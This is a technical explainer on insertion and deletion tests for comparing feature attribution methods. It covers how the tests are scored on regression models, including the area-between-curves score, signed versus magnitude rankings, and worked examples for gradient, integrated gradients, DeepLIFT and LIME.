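# Insertion and deletion tests for comparing feature attribution methods on regression models

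## What is an insertion or deletion test?

Insertion and deletion tests evaluate feature attribution methods, which explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning a number to each input. The tests come from image recognition, where the inputs are pixels and the prediction is the probability that a picture shows, for example, a goldfish. Each test changes the inputs in the order that the method ranks them and records the model's output after each change. If the top-ranked inputs drive the prediction, the output should change a lot early on. The area under the curve of recorded outputs gives a score for how early the output changes.

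### Attributions without an answer key

In these tests, a model is a function f that takes an input x with n predictors, x₁ to xₙ, and returns a number f(x). For a house, the predictors might be floor area, number of bedrooms and the presence of a gym, and f(x) might be an estimated price. For a photograph, the predictors are pixels and f(x) is the probability of a class. The tests require running f but not knowing how it works internally.

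The attributions here are local, so they concern one input rather than a whole dataset. Floor area could be the strongest predictor of price across a city and still not explain why one flat costs more than another of the same size. A local attribution involves two points. The *target point* x is the observation whose prediction needs explaining, and the *reference point* x' (called the baseline in many papers) is the point it is compared with. The attribution gives each predictor a number for its effect on the change in prediction between the two points.

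In a linear model, where f(x) is a weighted sum of the predictors plus a constant, these numbers are easy to find. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) multiplies each predictor's weight by the difference between its values at the two points, and the products add up exactly to the difference between the two predictions. Most models that need explaining aren't linear, and for those, different methods give different numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

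There is usually no known correct answer against which to check an attribution method. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) cites one reason, which is that identifying the causes of an effect is harder than identifying the effects of a cause. We can see the effect of a pixel by changing it, but there may be several defensible ways to divide the credit for a prediction among the many pixels that jointly produced it.

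Some datasets are built so that the relevant pixels are roughly known. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) describes one whose makers pasted objects onto background scenes and then trained a model to classify either the object or the scene. But this kind of check works only on the dataset built for it.

Without a ground truth, one can ask people whether an explanation looks sensible, but a model might rely on different evidence than a person would. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. An attribution that highlights the road scores worse against a human-drawn box around the car, even if the road produced the classification. Another option is to write down axioms that any good method should satisfy, but as Gevaert and colleagues point out, several methods can satisfy the same axioms and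 still give different attributions for the same prediction.

Insertion and deletion tests are experiments on the model itself. Such experiments are meant to measure faithfulness, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input.

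### The original tests on images

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two tests alongside RISE, their own attribution method, which hides random parts of an image thousands of times and gives high scores to the pixels that tend to be visible when the class probability is high. Their deletion test runs as follows:

1. Give the classifier the intact photograph and record the probability of the class it predicts.
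2. Set the highest-ranked batch of pixels to zero and record the probability of that same class again.
3. Carry on down the ranking, batch by batch, until the image is blank.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve, or AUC. (This has nothing to do with the AUC of ROC curves, which measures a classifier's accuracy.)

If the ranking is good, the probability drops quickly and the area is small. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores all the original pixels, again from the highest-ranked down. A good ranking makes the probability rise quickly, so a large area is better.

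Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred image because pixels added to a blank canvas can mislead the classifier. If the first pixels happen to form an oval, for example, the classifier may well return "balloon". A blurred canvas reduces this problem because it leaves no sharp edges around the new pixels. The deletion test uses blank pixels instead, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so the probability hardly falls. These choices are practical fixes rather than consequences of a theory, and they have become the convention. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) still uses zeros for deletion and blur for insertion.

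RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion with the classifier ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. LIME, an older method that fits a simple linear model around the input, scored 0.122 and 0.694. RISE scored better on both tests, but only slightly better on deletion.

For example, Hama and colleagues crop a photograph of an albatross to 224 by 224 pixels and give it to EfficientNet-B0, a standard image classifier, which identifies the bird correctly and with high confidence. They rank the pixels with a smoothed form of integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slopes of f along a path from the reference to the target. The bird's face ranks highest, especially the eye and beak. Replacing the pixels with black in that order gives a deletion AUC of 0.27.

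The score of 0.27 is the average probability of "albatross" over the whole deletion. Hama and colleagues read it as meaning that about 27 per cent of the pixels must be removed before the albatross disappears completely from the classifier's output. That reading is handy, but it's exact only if the probability stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0 at the 27 per cent mark. A steady decline from 1 to 0 over the first 54 per cent of the pixels would give the same score. The score also depends on the black background. Other backgrounds give the same ranking very different scores, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the choice can change which method scores best.

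The general idea is older than RISE. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) replaced 100 blocks of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7 per cent of each image, with random noise, starting with the block that a method ranked highest. They named this order "most relevant first", or MoRF. After each replacement they recorded how far the classifier's score had fallen from its starting value. They averaged these falls over the steps and over 5,040 images per dataset to get the area over the perturbation curve, for which larger is better.

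Samek and colleagues also ordered the blocks at random as a control, which every later version of the test needs. On one of their three datasets, heatmaps made from the plain slope of the classifier's score did worse than the random ordering.

The reverse order is called "least relevant first", or LeRF. Putting the top k pixels onto a blank canvas produces the same image as deleting all the others from the photograph, provided the background is the same, so MoRF insertion is LeRF deletion run backwards. MoRF deletion is a different experiment. A catalogue of evaluation measures kept by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists more than seventy papers that use curves of this family. It describes MoRF deletion as a test of whether the highlighted inputs are necessary for the prediction, and MoRF insertion as a test of whether they are sufficient.

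The insertion and deletion tests can disagree, as they do for the albatross image. Removing the top-ranked pixels lowers the model's albatross score fairly quickly, but showing only those pixels on the black background doesn't restore it. The insertion AUC there is only 0.20, which is poor because higher is better on this test.

### When the output is a price or a mass

Most early uses of the tests were on images or text, according to Hama and colleagues. They apply the tests to two regression models, which predict a quantity. One predicts the price of a house in Bangalore, and the other predicts a mass computed from the debris of electron collisions at CERN. They prefer the tests of Petsiuk and colleagues to the older curve because those tests continue until every predictor has changed. Several other parts of the tests don't carry over as easily to regression.

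The most basic difference in regression is that there is no class confidence to reduce. When a classifier's probability rises, its answer has more support. Shanklin and colleagues restrict their analysis to scores of that kind, and note that regression would first require deciding which changes in the output count in an explanation's favour. A predicted price of 8 million rupees can rise or fall as the inputs change, but neither direction means more support for the prediction.

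Regression outputs also have no natural zero. A classifier's output can be measured from its decision boundary, but a price can only be compared with other prices. Letzgus and colleagues therefore want the question to state a reference value, and they show why with an auction. Two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, and the higher bid sets the price. Explaining the price relative to zero gives the two bidders roughly equal credit. Explaining it relative to the seller's base price of 1,000 gives the first bidder all the credit, because the second wouldn't have bought at that price anyway.

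In a table of houses, the reference can be another house. Blank and blurred images are artificial inputs that stand for missing information, but Hama and colleagues allow both the target and the reference to be real observations. The question is then why the model prices the two houses differently. The curve starts at one house's predicted price and ends at the other's, and neither is generally near zero. Between the ends, the model predicts prices for *hybrid points*, inputs with some values from the target and the rest from the reference.

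Suppose the model predicts a price of 8.0 million rupees for the target house and 8.2 million for the reference house. The reference house has more floor area, which adds 1.5 million to the prediction, and a gym, which adds 0.4 million, but it has fewer bedrooms, which subtracts 1.7 million. The two predictions are almost equal, but there are still three larger effects to explain, which nearly cancel out.

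The signs of the attributions also matter. If these predictors were ranked only by the absolute size of their attributions, bedrooms would come first and floor area second, and their effects would largely cancel. Hama and colleagues keep the signs and use two orders. The insertion order starts with the predictor whose attribution indicates the largest rise in the prediction, and the deletion order is the reverse. Both tests go from the target to the reference, unlike the image tests, where insertion starts with the blurred image. The name "deletion" is kept by analogy, because the deletion test first removes whatever was keeping the prediction high.

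| Predictors changed | Insertion order (million rupees) | Deletion order (million rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| One | 9.5 (floor area) | 6.3 (bedrooms) |
| Two | 9.9 (gym) | 6.7 (gym) |
| All three | 8.2 (bedrooms) | 8.2 (floor area) |

With a perfect ranking, the insertion curve rises and then falls, while the deletion curve falls and then rises. For an image, one would expect a good curve to move mostly in one direction. The area between the curve and zero would consist mainly of the roughly 8 million that the two houses have in common, so Hama and colleagues instead measure the area between the curve and the straight line joining its ends.

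The house example is easy because its model is additive, meaning the effect of changing one predictor does not depend on the values of the others. The gym adds 0.4 million in both columns of the table, even though it comes after floor area in one and after bedrooms in the other.

An interaction is the part of a change in prediction that appears only when two or more predictors change together. If floor area alone added 1.5 million and the gym alone added 0.4 million, but both together added 2.2 million, the interaction would be the remaining 0.3 million.

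## How is the test scored for a regression model?

Hama and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2023) measure the area between the prediction curve and the straight line joining its ends, once for the insertion order and once for the deletion order.

### The calculation

1. Take a target point x and a reference point x'. Use the attribution method to give each predictor a number for the effect of changing its value from the target's to the reference's.
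2. Sort the predictors by these numbers, signs included, from the largest rise to the largest fall. This is the insertion order.
3. Build n + 1 points. The first, z₀, is the target itself. For z₁, give the first predictor in the order its reference value. For z₂, change the second predictor as well, and so on up to zₙ, which is the reference.
4. Run the model on all n + 1 points and add up the predictions.
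5. Reverse the order and repeat steps 3 and 4. This is the deletion test.

After step 2, only the order of the attributions matters, so two methods that put the predictors in the same order get the same score, even if their attribution values are very different. Both orders share their first and last points, so the whole test needs 2n predictions for a model with n predictors. The Bangalore house model has 38 predictors, so its test needs 76 predictions.

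The sum in step 4 is the AUC:

AUC = f(z₀) + f(z₁) + … + f(zₙ)

The matching quantity for the straight line is the AUL, the area under the line. The line's average height is halfway between the two end predictions, so

AUL = (n + 1)/2 × (f(x) + f(x'))

The two scores are then

insertion ABC = AUC of the insertion order − AUL

deletion ABC = AUL − AUC of the deletion order

The ABC, or "area between the curves", is signed, so any stretch where the insertion curve falls below the line lowers the insertion score. Larger is better for both scores, unlike in the image tests, where a smaller deletion score is better.

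The AUC is a sum of n + 1 heights, which is larger than the area under the line segments joining the points by half of f(x) + f(x'). The sum for the straight line is too large by the same amount, so the error cancels, and the ABC is exactly the area between the curve and the straight line.

Suppose a model prices a target house at 10. Replacing its floor area with the reference house's adds 6 to the price, replacing its number of bedrooms adds 1, and replacing a binary amenity subtracts 4. The model is additive, and the attribution method has found all three effects correctly.

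| Predictors changed | Insertion curve | Straight line | Deletion curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One | 16 (area) | 11 | 6 (amenity) |
| Two | 17 (bedrooms) | 12 | 7 (bedrooms) |
| All three | 13 (amenity) | 13 | 13 (area) |
| Sum | 56 | 46 | 36 |

Both ABCs are 10. If the method had put the amenity ahead of the bedrooms, the insertion curve would have been 10, 16, 12, 13, and the insertion ABC would have dropped to 5.

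### Why a straight line and not the horizontal axis?

For a single pair of points, the AUL is the same whatever the order of the features, so subtracting it can't change which method wins or by how much. Subtracting it does make the score easier to interpret. In the earlier example of two houses, 32.4 million of the 35.6 million rupees in the insertion AUC lie under the line, and only the other 3.2 million come from the ranking.

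The AUC also depends on the zero point of the output scale. If a model predicts temperature, switching from Celsius to kelvin adds about 273 to every prediction and raises the AUC accordingly, but doesn't change the ABC.

Measuring from the line also means that, for any additive model, a random ordering scores zero on average. In the table's example, the six possible orders have insertion ABCs of 10, 5, 5, −5, −5 and −10, which average to zero. A negative score is therefore worse than chance, although interactions between features can shift the average away from zero. Measured from the horizontal axis, a random ordering would average 46, which is hard to interpret on its own.

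### Direction, symmetry and units

The insertion test always starts with the predictor that supposedly raises the prediction most, even if the reference has a lower prediction than the target. Hama and colleagues considered making the direction depend on which of the two predictions is higher. That would be closer to the image tests, where a photograph normally has a higher class probability than its blank or blurred version. But the rule is undefined when the two predictions are equal, and a tiny change around equality would reverse the roles of the two tests. If the gym in the earlier example added 0.1 million rupees instead of 0.4 million, the reference house would cost 7.9 million instead of 8.2 million, and the insertion test would start with the bedrooms, which lower the price. This reversal would be harmless in an additive model, where the two ABCs are equal, but they can differ in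 a model with interactions.

Swapping the target and the reference leaves each area unchanged, provided that the attributions change sign when the two points are swapped. In the table's example, restoring the amenity then adds 4, restoring the bedrooms subtracts 1 and restoring the area subtracts 6. The insertion curve becomes 13, 17, 16, 10, which is the old curve read backwards, and the deletion curve reverses in the same way. If a method uses only the slope of the model at the target, its ranking may not reverse exactly, and then the areas can change.

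ABC and ABC/n both have the same units as the model's output. For a model that predicts dollars, Hama and colleagues describe ABC/n as the "dollars explained per feature". ABC/n is the average height of the insertion curve above the line, or of the line above the deletion curve. In the table's example, it is 10/3, or about 3.3 units of money.

I would be careful about comparing even this figure between datasets. If we add a fourth predictor with no effect to the example and rank it correctly, the insertion curve becomes 10, 16, 17, 17, 13. The ABC rises to 15.5 and ABC/n to about 3.9, although the model and the effects haven't changed. This isn't a problem within one dataset, because every method ranks the same predictors.

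### The formula for additive models

In an additive model, the prediction is a constant plus a separate function fⱼ(xⱼ) for each predictor. Number the predictors by their position in the order, and let

δⱼ = fⱼ(x'ⱼ) − fⱼ(xⱼ)

be the effect of changing the one in position j. This effect enters the curve at step j and stays until the end, so it appears in n − j + 1 of the predictions. Therefore

AUC = (n + 1) f(x) + Σⱼ (n − j + 1) δⱼ

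The reference prediction is f(x) plus all the effects, which gives

AUL = (n + 1) f(x) + (n + 1)/2 × Σⱼ δⱼ

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

ABC = Σⱼ ((n + 1)/2 − j) δⱼ

So the insertion ABC is a weighted sum of the effects, with weights that fall by 1 at each position. For three predictors, the weights are 1, 0 and −1, and the example's score is 6 − (−4) = 10. The effect of the bedrooms has a weight of 0 because it is in the middle.

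The best order runs from the largest δⱼ to the smallest. Swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order raises the ABC by the difference between their effects, and repeating this until no neighbours are out of order gives the descending sort. Confusing two predictors with nearly equal effects therefore barely lowers the ABC, while putting a strong negative effect ahead of a strong positive one lowers it a lot.

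Hama and colleagues give the correct formula, but their next sentence has a sign reversed. In it, they recommend sorting by decreasing values of fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x'ⱼ), which would put the amenity first and the floor area last and give an insertion ABC of −10, the worst possible.

Reversing the order negates each weight, and the deletion ABC subtracts the curve from the line instead of the line from the curve. The two sign changes cancel, so the insertion and deletion scores are always equal in an additive model.

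When the insertion and deletion scores differ, Hama and colleagues suggest adding them. The AUL cancels in the sum, leaving the AUC of the insertion order minus the AUC of the deletion order, which is 56 − 36 = 20 in the example.

### Other signed scores

An earlier regression score comes from time series forecasting. Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, adapted the area over the perturbation curve of Samek and colleagues and called the result AOPCR. It is the average fall in the prediction as the K highest-ranked inputs disappear one by one:

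AOPCR = (1/K) × Σₖ (f(x) − E[f(x without its top k inputs)]), for k = 1 to K

The test replaces each removed input with a random value from that feature's own distribution, rather than using a single reference point, and E is the average over many such draws. For models that forecast several steps ahead, the score is also averaged over those steps.

Ozyegen and colleagues set K to 10. One of their datasets contains a drugstore chain's sales records, with ten features over 30 days. Each forecast therefore has 300 inputs, and the score covers only about 3 per cent of them. They report separate scores for the inputs that supposedly push the forecast up and those that push it down. One method they tested is SHAP, which averages an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. With an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, and sales scaled from 0 to 1, SHAP's rankings scored 0.095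 and −0.098. Random rankings scored almost exactly zero on both.

AOPCR measures changes from f(x), so its baseline is horizontal. This matters little for the first few inputs but would distort the score if the test ran to the end. In the house example with its fixed reference, the deletion curve of 10, 6, 7, 13 has falls of 4, 3 and −3, which average 1.3. The insertion curve has falls of −6, −7 and −3, which average −5.3. The ranking is perfect in both directions, but one score looks four times as strong as the other because the reference house is more expensive. Using the sloping line as the baseline removes that difference.

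Ozyegen and colleagues also propose measuring the percentage of inputs that must be removed before the prediction changes by 10 per cent. This threshold score can disagree with AOPCR. For the same LSTM, SHAP did better on AOPCR than a simpler method that replaces one input at a time with its average, but worse on the threshold score. I think the threshold score is the less natural choice for regression, because a percentage change in the prediction makes sense only if the output has a meaningful zero.

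Directional insertion, a more recent score from Murphy and Shrestha's *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026), is another form of the combined score. They reveal the input's features in descending order of attribution, then again in ascending order, and subtract the second AUC from the first. They don't cite the paper by Hama and colleagues, so they may well have arrived at the idea independently.

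Revealing features means moving from the reference to the target, but as shown above, the direction of travel doesn't change the areas. The remaining difference is the horizontal axis, which runs over the fraction of features revealed, from 0 to 1, instead of from 0 to n. This divides every area by n. The corrections for the two end points are the same for both curves and cancel, so

directional insertion = (AUC descending − AUC ascending)/n = (insertion ABC + deletion ABC)/n

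For the house example, this is 20/3, or about 6.7. The equality holds when both scores use the same reference point and join the predictions with line segments. If the AUC is instead a plain average of the n + 1 predictions, the divisor is n + 1.

### Ranking by sign or by magnitude

Many regression tests ignore signs, ranking features by the absolute size of their attributions and recording the absolute change in the prediction. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, does this because masking an important feature can move a regression output either up or down. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains neural networks for Earth-system modelling, plots |f(x) − f(x without the top k inputs)| in standard deviations of the target variable and uses the area under that curve as the score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes a related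 measure, the prediction gap on important features, which Agarwal and colleagues class as a test of faithfulness. This measure is the average absolute change in the prediction when random noise is added to the top k features. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) also ranks features by absolute value, but it sums the distance between the full prediction and the prediction from only the top features as more of them become known.

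Ranking by magnitude is a reasonable thing to want. Someone who asks which two predictors matter most for a price probably wants the floor area (+6) and the amenity (−4), not the floor area and the bedrooms (+1). But opposite effects cancel, as they did in the earlier house example, and this can spoil the absolute-change curve. Here are the two orders side by side:

| Order of change | Insertion ABC | Sum of absolute changes from f(x) | Sum of the first two absolute steps |
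|---|---|---|---|
| Area, bedrooms, amenity (by sign) | 10 | 6 + 7 + 3 = 16 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| Area, amenity, bedrooms (by magnitude) | 5 | 6 + 2 + 3 = 11 | 6 + 4 = 10 |

The magnitude ranking scores lower than the signed ranking on the absolute-change curve, even though the curve is supposed to test magnitude. Changing the amenity undoes most of the effect of changing the area, so the curve falls from 6 to 2.

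Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, found this problem in tests of time series classifiers. They used integrated gradients to rank the inputs of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, then masked the top 10 per cent. Ranking by signed attribution left 85.5 per cent of the predictions unchanged. Ranking by the magnitude of the same attributions left 97.4 per cent unchanged, which made the method look much worse.

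They fix this by adding up the absolute changes between consecutive steps, so that a rise and a later fall both count instead of cancelling out. The last column of the table shows this sum for two steps, and the magnitude ranking now scores better. The result also flipped on the hospital data, where the magnitude ranking scored 0.342 and the signed one 0.248. The sum has to stop early, though, because in an additive model the total over all steps is the same in any order, which is 11 for the three steps in the house example.

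*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) avoids the cancellation differently. It scores signed rankings by the model's output and magnitude rankings by the model's accuracy, since removing features by absolute size isn't meant to push the output in any particular direction. But accuracy depends on the true answers as well as on the model, so removing an input that the model relies on wrongly can improve accuracy, as Jang and colleagues point out.

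In practice, the choice between signed and magnitude rankings may not matter much to an accuracy test. Hama and colleagues overwrote the top-ranked features with typical values, retrained the model and measured its error. They expected magnitude rankings to do clearly better, but signed rankings did nearly as well. The error rose almost in a straight line as more features were overwritten, so neither ranking was very good at identifying the features that the retrained models needed. One possible reason they give is that other predictors could replace the missing ones.

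The ABC also misses some errors, because a signed ranking doesn't compare the size of a rise with the size of a fall. Suppose a method gives the area +2, the bedrooms +1 and the amenity −9. The method wrongly makes the amenity the most important predictor, but the signed order is still correct, so both ABCs are a perfect 10. A magnitude ranking would put the amenity first and expose the error. If a method instead gives the amenity +4 rather than −4, the magnitude ranking is right but the sign is wrong, and the insertion ABC drops from 10 to 5. Murphy and Shrestha report both kinds of score for their regression models. Alongside directional insertion, they measure the absolute change in the prediction when the model keeps only the top 20 per cent of features by magnitude, and again when it loses them.

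## How does each attribution method rank the predictors?

Hama and colleagues compare six attribution methods: the plain gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and Kernel SHAP. The first four use the model's gradients or a close substitute, while LIME and Kernel SHAP need only its predictions. For insertion and deletion tests, it matters more whether the attributions depend on the reference point, because that point is one endpoint of both tests. A method that ignores it ranks the predictors for a different comparison.

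A model with two predictors is enough to show this. Let

f(a, b) = a² + 3b

where a is continuous and b is binary. The target is (1, 0), with a prediction of 1, and the reference is (3, 1), with a prediction of 12. Changing a from 1 to 3 adds 8 and changing b from 0 to 1 adds 3, whichever comes first. If a method puts a first, the insertion curve is 1, 9, 12 and the insertion ABC is +2.5. If it puts b first, the curve is 1, 4, 12 and the ABC is −2.5. The model is additive, so the deletion ABC is the same as the insertion ABC in both cases.

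| Method | Attribution of a | Attribution of b | Insertion ABC | Depends on the reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | 3 | −2.5 | No |
| Input times gradient | 2 | 0 | +2.5 or −2.5, depending on a sign convention | No |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 3 | +2.5 | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | 8 | 3 | +2.5 | Yes |
| LIME with local slopes | 2 | 3 | −2.5 | No |
| LIME with on/off features | 8 | 3 | +2.5 | Yes |
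| Kernel SHAP | 8 | 3 | +2.5 | Yes |

### The plain gradient

The plain gradient uses the slope of the model at the target as the attribution:

Aⱼ = ∂f/∂xⱼ, evaluated at x

In the example, the slope in a is 2a, which is 2 at the target, and the slope in b is 3. The gradient therefore ranks b first and gets the worse of the two possible scores. The slope in b exists only if the model accepts values of b between 0 and 1, which is the idea behind casting.

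One reason is that a slope is an effect per unit, and a changes by two units while b changes by one. Multiplying each slope by the change in its predictor gives 4 and 3, which ranks them correctly. But 4 is only half the true effect of a, because a² gets steeper between 1 and 3. The gradient also doesn't depend on the direction of the change. If the reference had a = 0, changing a would lower the prediction by 1, but the attribution would still be +2.

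The slope can even be zero for a predictor that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although the prediction is 1 higher than at x = 0. A price model that levels off for very large flats would have the same problem with floor area.

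The ranking also depends on the units. Hama and colleagues divide their continuous predictors by their standard deviations before training. If a had a standard deviation of 2, its slope would be 4 per standard deviation and a would rank first, even though the model and the two points were the same.

Gradient attributions became popular as saliency maps for images, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed for each class. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that these maps use the absolute value of the slope, which hides any evidence against the prediction. Hama and colleagues ran the plain gradient with the default settings of Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, but don't report whether those settings keep the sign, which the ABC needs.

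The gradient takes very little compute. For a neural network, one backward pass computes all n slopes by applying the chain rule from the output back to the inputs.

### Input times gradient

Input times gradient multiplies each slope by the value of the predictor at the target:

Aⱼ = xⱼ × ∂f/∂xⱼ

The attribution of a is 1 × 2 = 2 and the attribution of b is 0 × 3 = 0. The second attribution would be zero however strongly the model depended on b, because b is zero at the target. In a table of houses, every amenity that the target house lacks would tie at zero.

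Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, explain that the method implicitly uses a reference point where every input is zero. The product xⱼ × ∂f/∂xⱼ is a linear estimate of how much the prediction changes as xⱼ goes from zero to its value at the target. The estimate for b is zero because b doesn't change between the reference point and the target.

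The ranking in the example therefore depends on convention. The formula as written measures the change from zero to the target, which ranks a first. The tests in this report measure the change away from the target, which reverses the signs. The scores are then −2 for a and 0 for b, so b ranks first. Neither ranking means much, because the implicit reference lowers a from 1 to 0, while the real reference raises it to 3.

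Hama and colleagues avoided the ties in the housing data by replacing the zeros in binary columns with −0.0001. In the example, b would then have an attribution of −0.0003, or +0.0003 after the signs are reversed, which is the right sign for an amenity that the reference house adds. The absent amenities would now be in order of their slopes, but their attributions would still be tiny. They would all rank between the predictors with clearly positive attributions and those with clearly negative ones, even if one of them had the largest effect of all.

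For the collision data, they applied the method to standardised inputs, which are zero at each predictor's average, so its implicit reference is an average collision.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, or IG, fixes both problems with the plain gradient. It averages the slope over the straight path from the target to the reference and multiplies the average by the actual change in the predictor:

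Aⱼ = (x'ⱼ − xⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x + t(x' − x)) dt

In practice, the calculation has four steps:

1. Place a number of evenly spaced points on the straight line between x and x'.
2. Compute the gradient of the model at each point.
3. Average the slopes for each predictor.
4. Multiply each average by the change in that predictor.

Along the path in the example, a = 1 + 2t, so its slope 2a rises steadily from 2 to 6. The average slope is 4 and a changes by 2, which gives 8. The slope in b is always 3 and b changes by 1, which gives 3. The average is slightly off with a finite number of points. For example, 500 points starting at the target and stopping just short of the reference give 7.992 for a.

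The attributions always add up to f(x') − f(x), which is 11 here. This property, called completeness, holds because the rate at which the prediction changes along the path is the sum of each predictor's slope times its change, and integrating that rate gives the total change. In an additive model, the slope in xⱼ depends only on xⱼ, so each attribution equals the effect δⱼ from the ABC formula, and sorting by IG gives the best possible order.

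Hama and colleagues' printed formula for IG is missing the factor (x'ⱼ − xⱼ). Without it, the example gives 4 and 3, which happens to be the right order. But if the target and the reference are swapped, the true effects become −8 and −3, so b should come first. The printed formula still gives 4 and 3, and the insertion ABC falls to −2.5. The omission is probably a misprint rather than an error in their experiments, because elsewhere they rely on the attributions adding up to the difference in predictions, which requires the factor.

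The sign of an IG attribution also depends on the direction of integration. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced IG, integrate from the reference to the target and use the factor (xⱼ − x'ⱼ). This gives attributions of −8 and −3 in the example, so sorting from largest to smallest would put b first. Anyone using that version has to reverse the signs before running the tests from target to reference.

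Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG with axioms, including completeness and equal treatment of predictors that play identical roles in the model, and argued that IG was the only method of its kind to satisfy them. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove that four other sets of axioms do single out IG within a class of methods. These results concern how to divide credit fairly and don't establish which order gives the largest ABC.

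Sundararajan and colleagues recommend between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations for each explanation, and Hama and colleagues used 500. The number of slopes grows linearly with the number of predictors, n, so 500 gradients contain 19,000 slopes when there are 38 predictors. IG needs a model with useful slopes, so it can't explain a decision tree, whose output is a step function that is flat almost everywhere.

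### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, looks inside a neural network. It compares the activity of every unit at the target with its activity at the reference, and it needs only a single backward pass:

1. Run the network on both points and record the input and output of every unit.
2. For each nonlinear unit, divide the change in its output by the change in its input. This ratio is the unit's multiplier, and using it in place of the slope is the *rescale rule*. For a linear connection, the multiplier is just the weight.
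3. Combine the multipliers from the output back to each predictor in the same way that the chain rule combines slopes.
4. Multiply the result for each predictor by the change in that predictor.

Suppose one unit in the network squares a. Its output goes from 1 to 9 as its input goes from 1 to 3, so its multiplier is 8/2 = 4. Multiplying this by the change in a, which is 2, gives 8. The multiplier for b is its weight, 3, and b changes by 1, which gives 3.

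The multiplier of 4 is also the average slope that IG finds by integrating. Ancona and colleagues therefore describe DeepLIFT as an approximation of IG in a single step, which replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with its average slope between the two points. The approximation can be wrong because the chain rule doesn't generally hold for average slopes. In the following pair of functions, the only difference is where the network subtracts 1:

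f₁ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

f₂ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

These two functions return the same output for every input. Both go from 0 to 1 as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (3, 1).

| Method | f₁: x₁ and x₂ | f₂: x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a serious flaw, since a different way of writing the same function shouldn't change the explanation. An insertion test wouldn't detect the flaw here, because x₁ comes first in every case.

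Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximated IG well in their experiments, especially for simple models. It failed for recurrent networks in which some units multiply signals together, where the attributions may not add up to the change in the prediction. Both models in the study by Hama and colleagues are multilayer perceptrons, which have no such units, so DeepLIFT should be more reliable there. It also needs far less computation than IG, since it replaces 500 gradient evaluations with a few passes through the network.

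### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME as a method for any model, including those without useful slopes. It draws perturbed versions of the target, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model g to the results. The coefficients of g are the attributions. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the perturbed inputs z. The weight π(z) is larger for inputs closer to the target, and Ω(g) is a penalty on complicated explanations.

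This leaves open how to perturb a predictor, and for tables the answer decides whether LIME uses the reference point at all. In the *on/off* form, each predictor has either its target value or its reference value. Let sₐ and s_b be switches that are 0 at the target value and 1 at the reference value. The model's predictions at the four hybrid points are then:

| sₐ | s_b | f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
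| 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 |

The linear model 1 + 8sₐ + 3s_b fits all four exactly, so LIME gives 8 and 3 whatever the weights are, unless a penalty shrinks the coefficients.

The *local slope* form instead draws continuous values around the target and fits g to the values themselves. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) analyses a version called C-LIME alongside SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. If the noise is normally distributed, the slope that best fits f converges to the average gradient over the same noise as the number of samples grows. The average slope of a² around a = 1 is 2, however wide the noise, so this form of LIME gives 2 and 3. It makes the same mistake as the plain gradient and gets an insertion ABC of −2.5.

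Hama and colleagues used the Captum version of LIME and gave it the same reference point as Kernel SHAP and IG. Only the on/off form of LIME uses a reference point, so they presumably tested that form.

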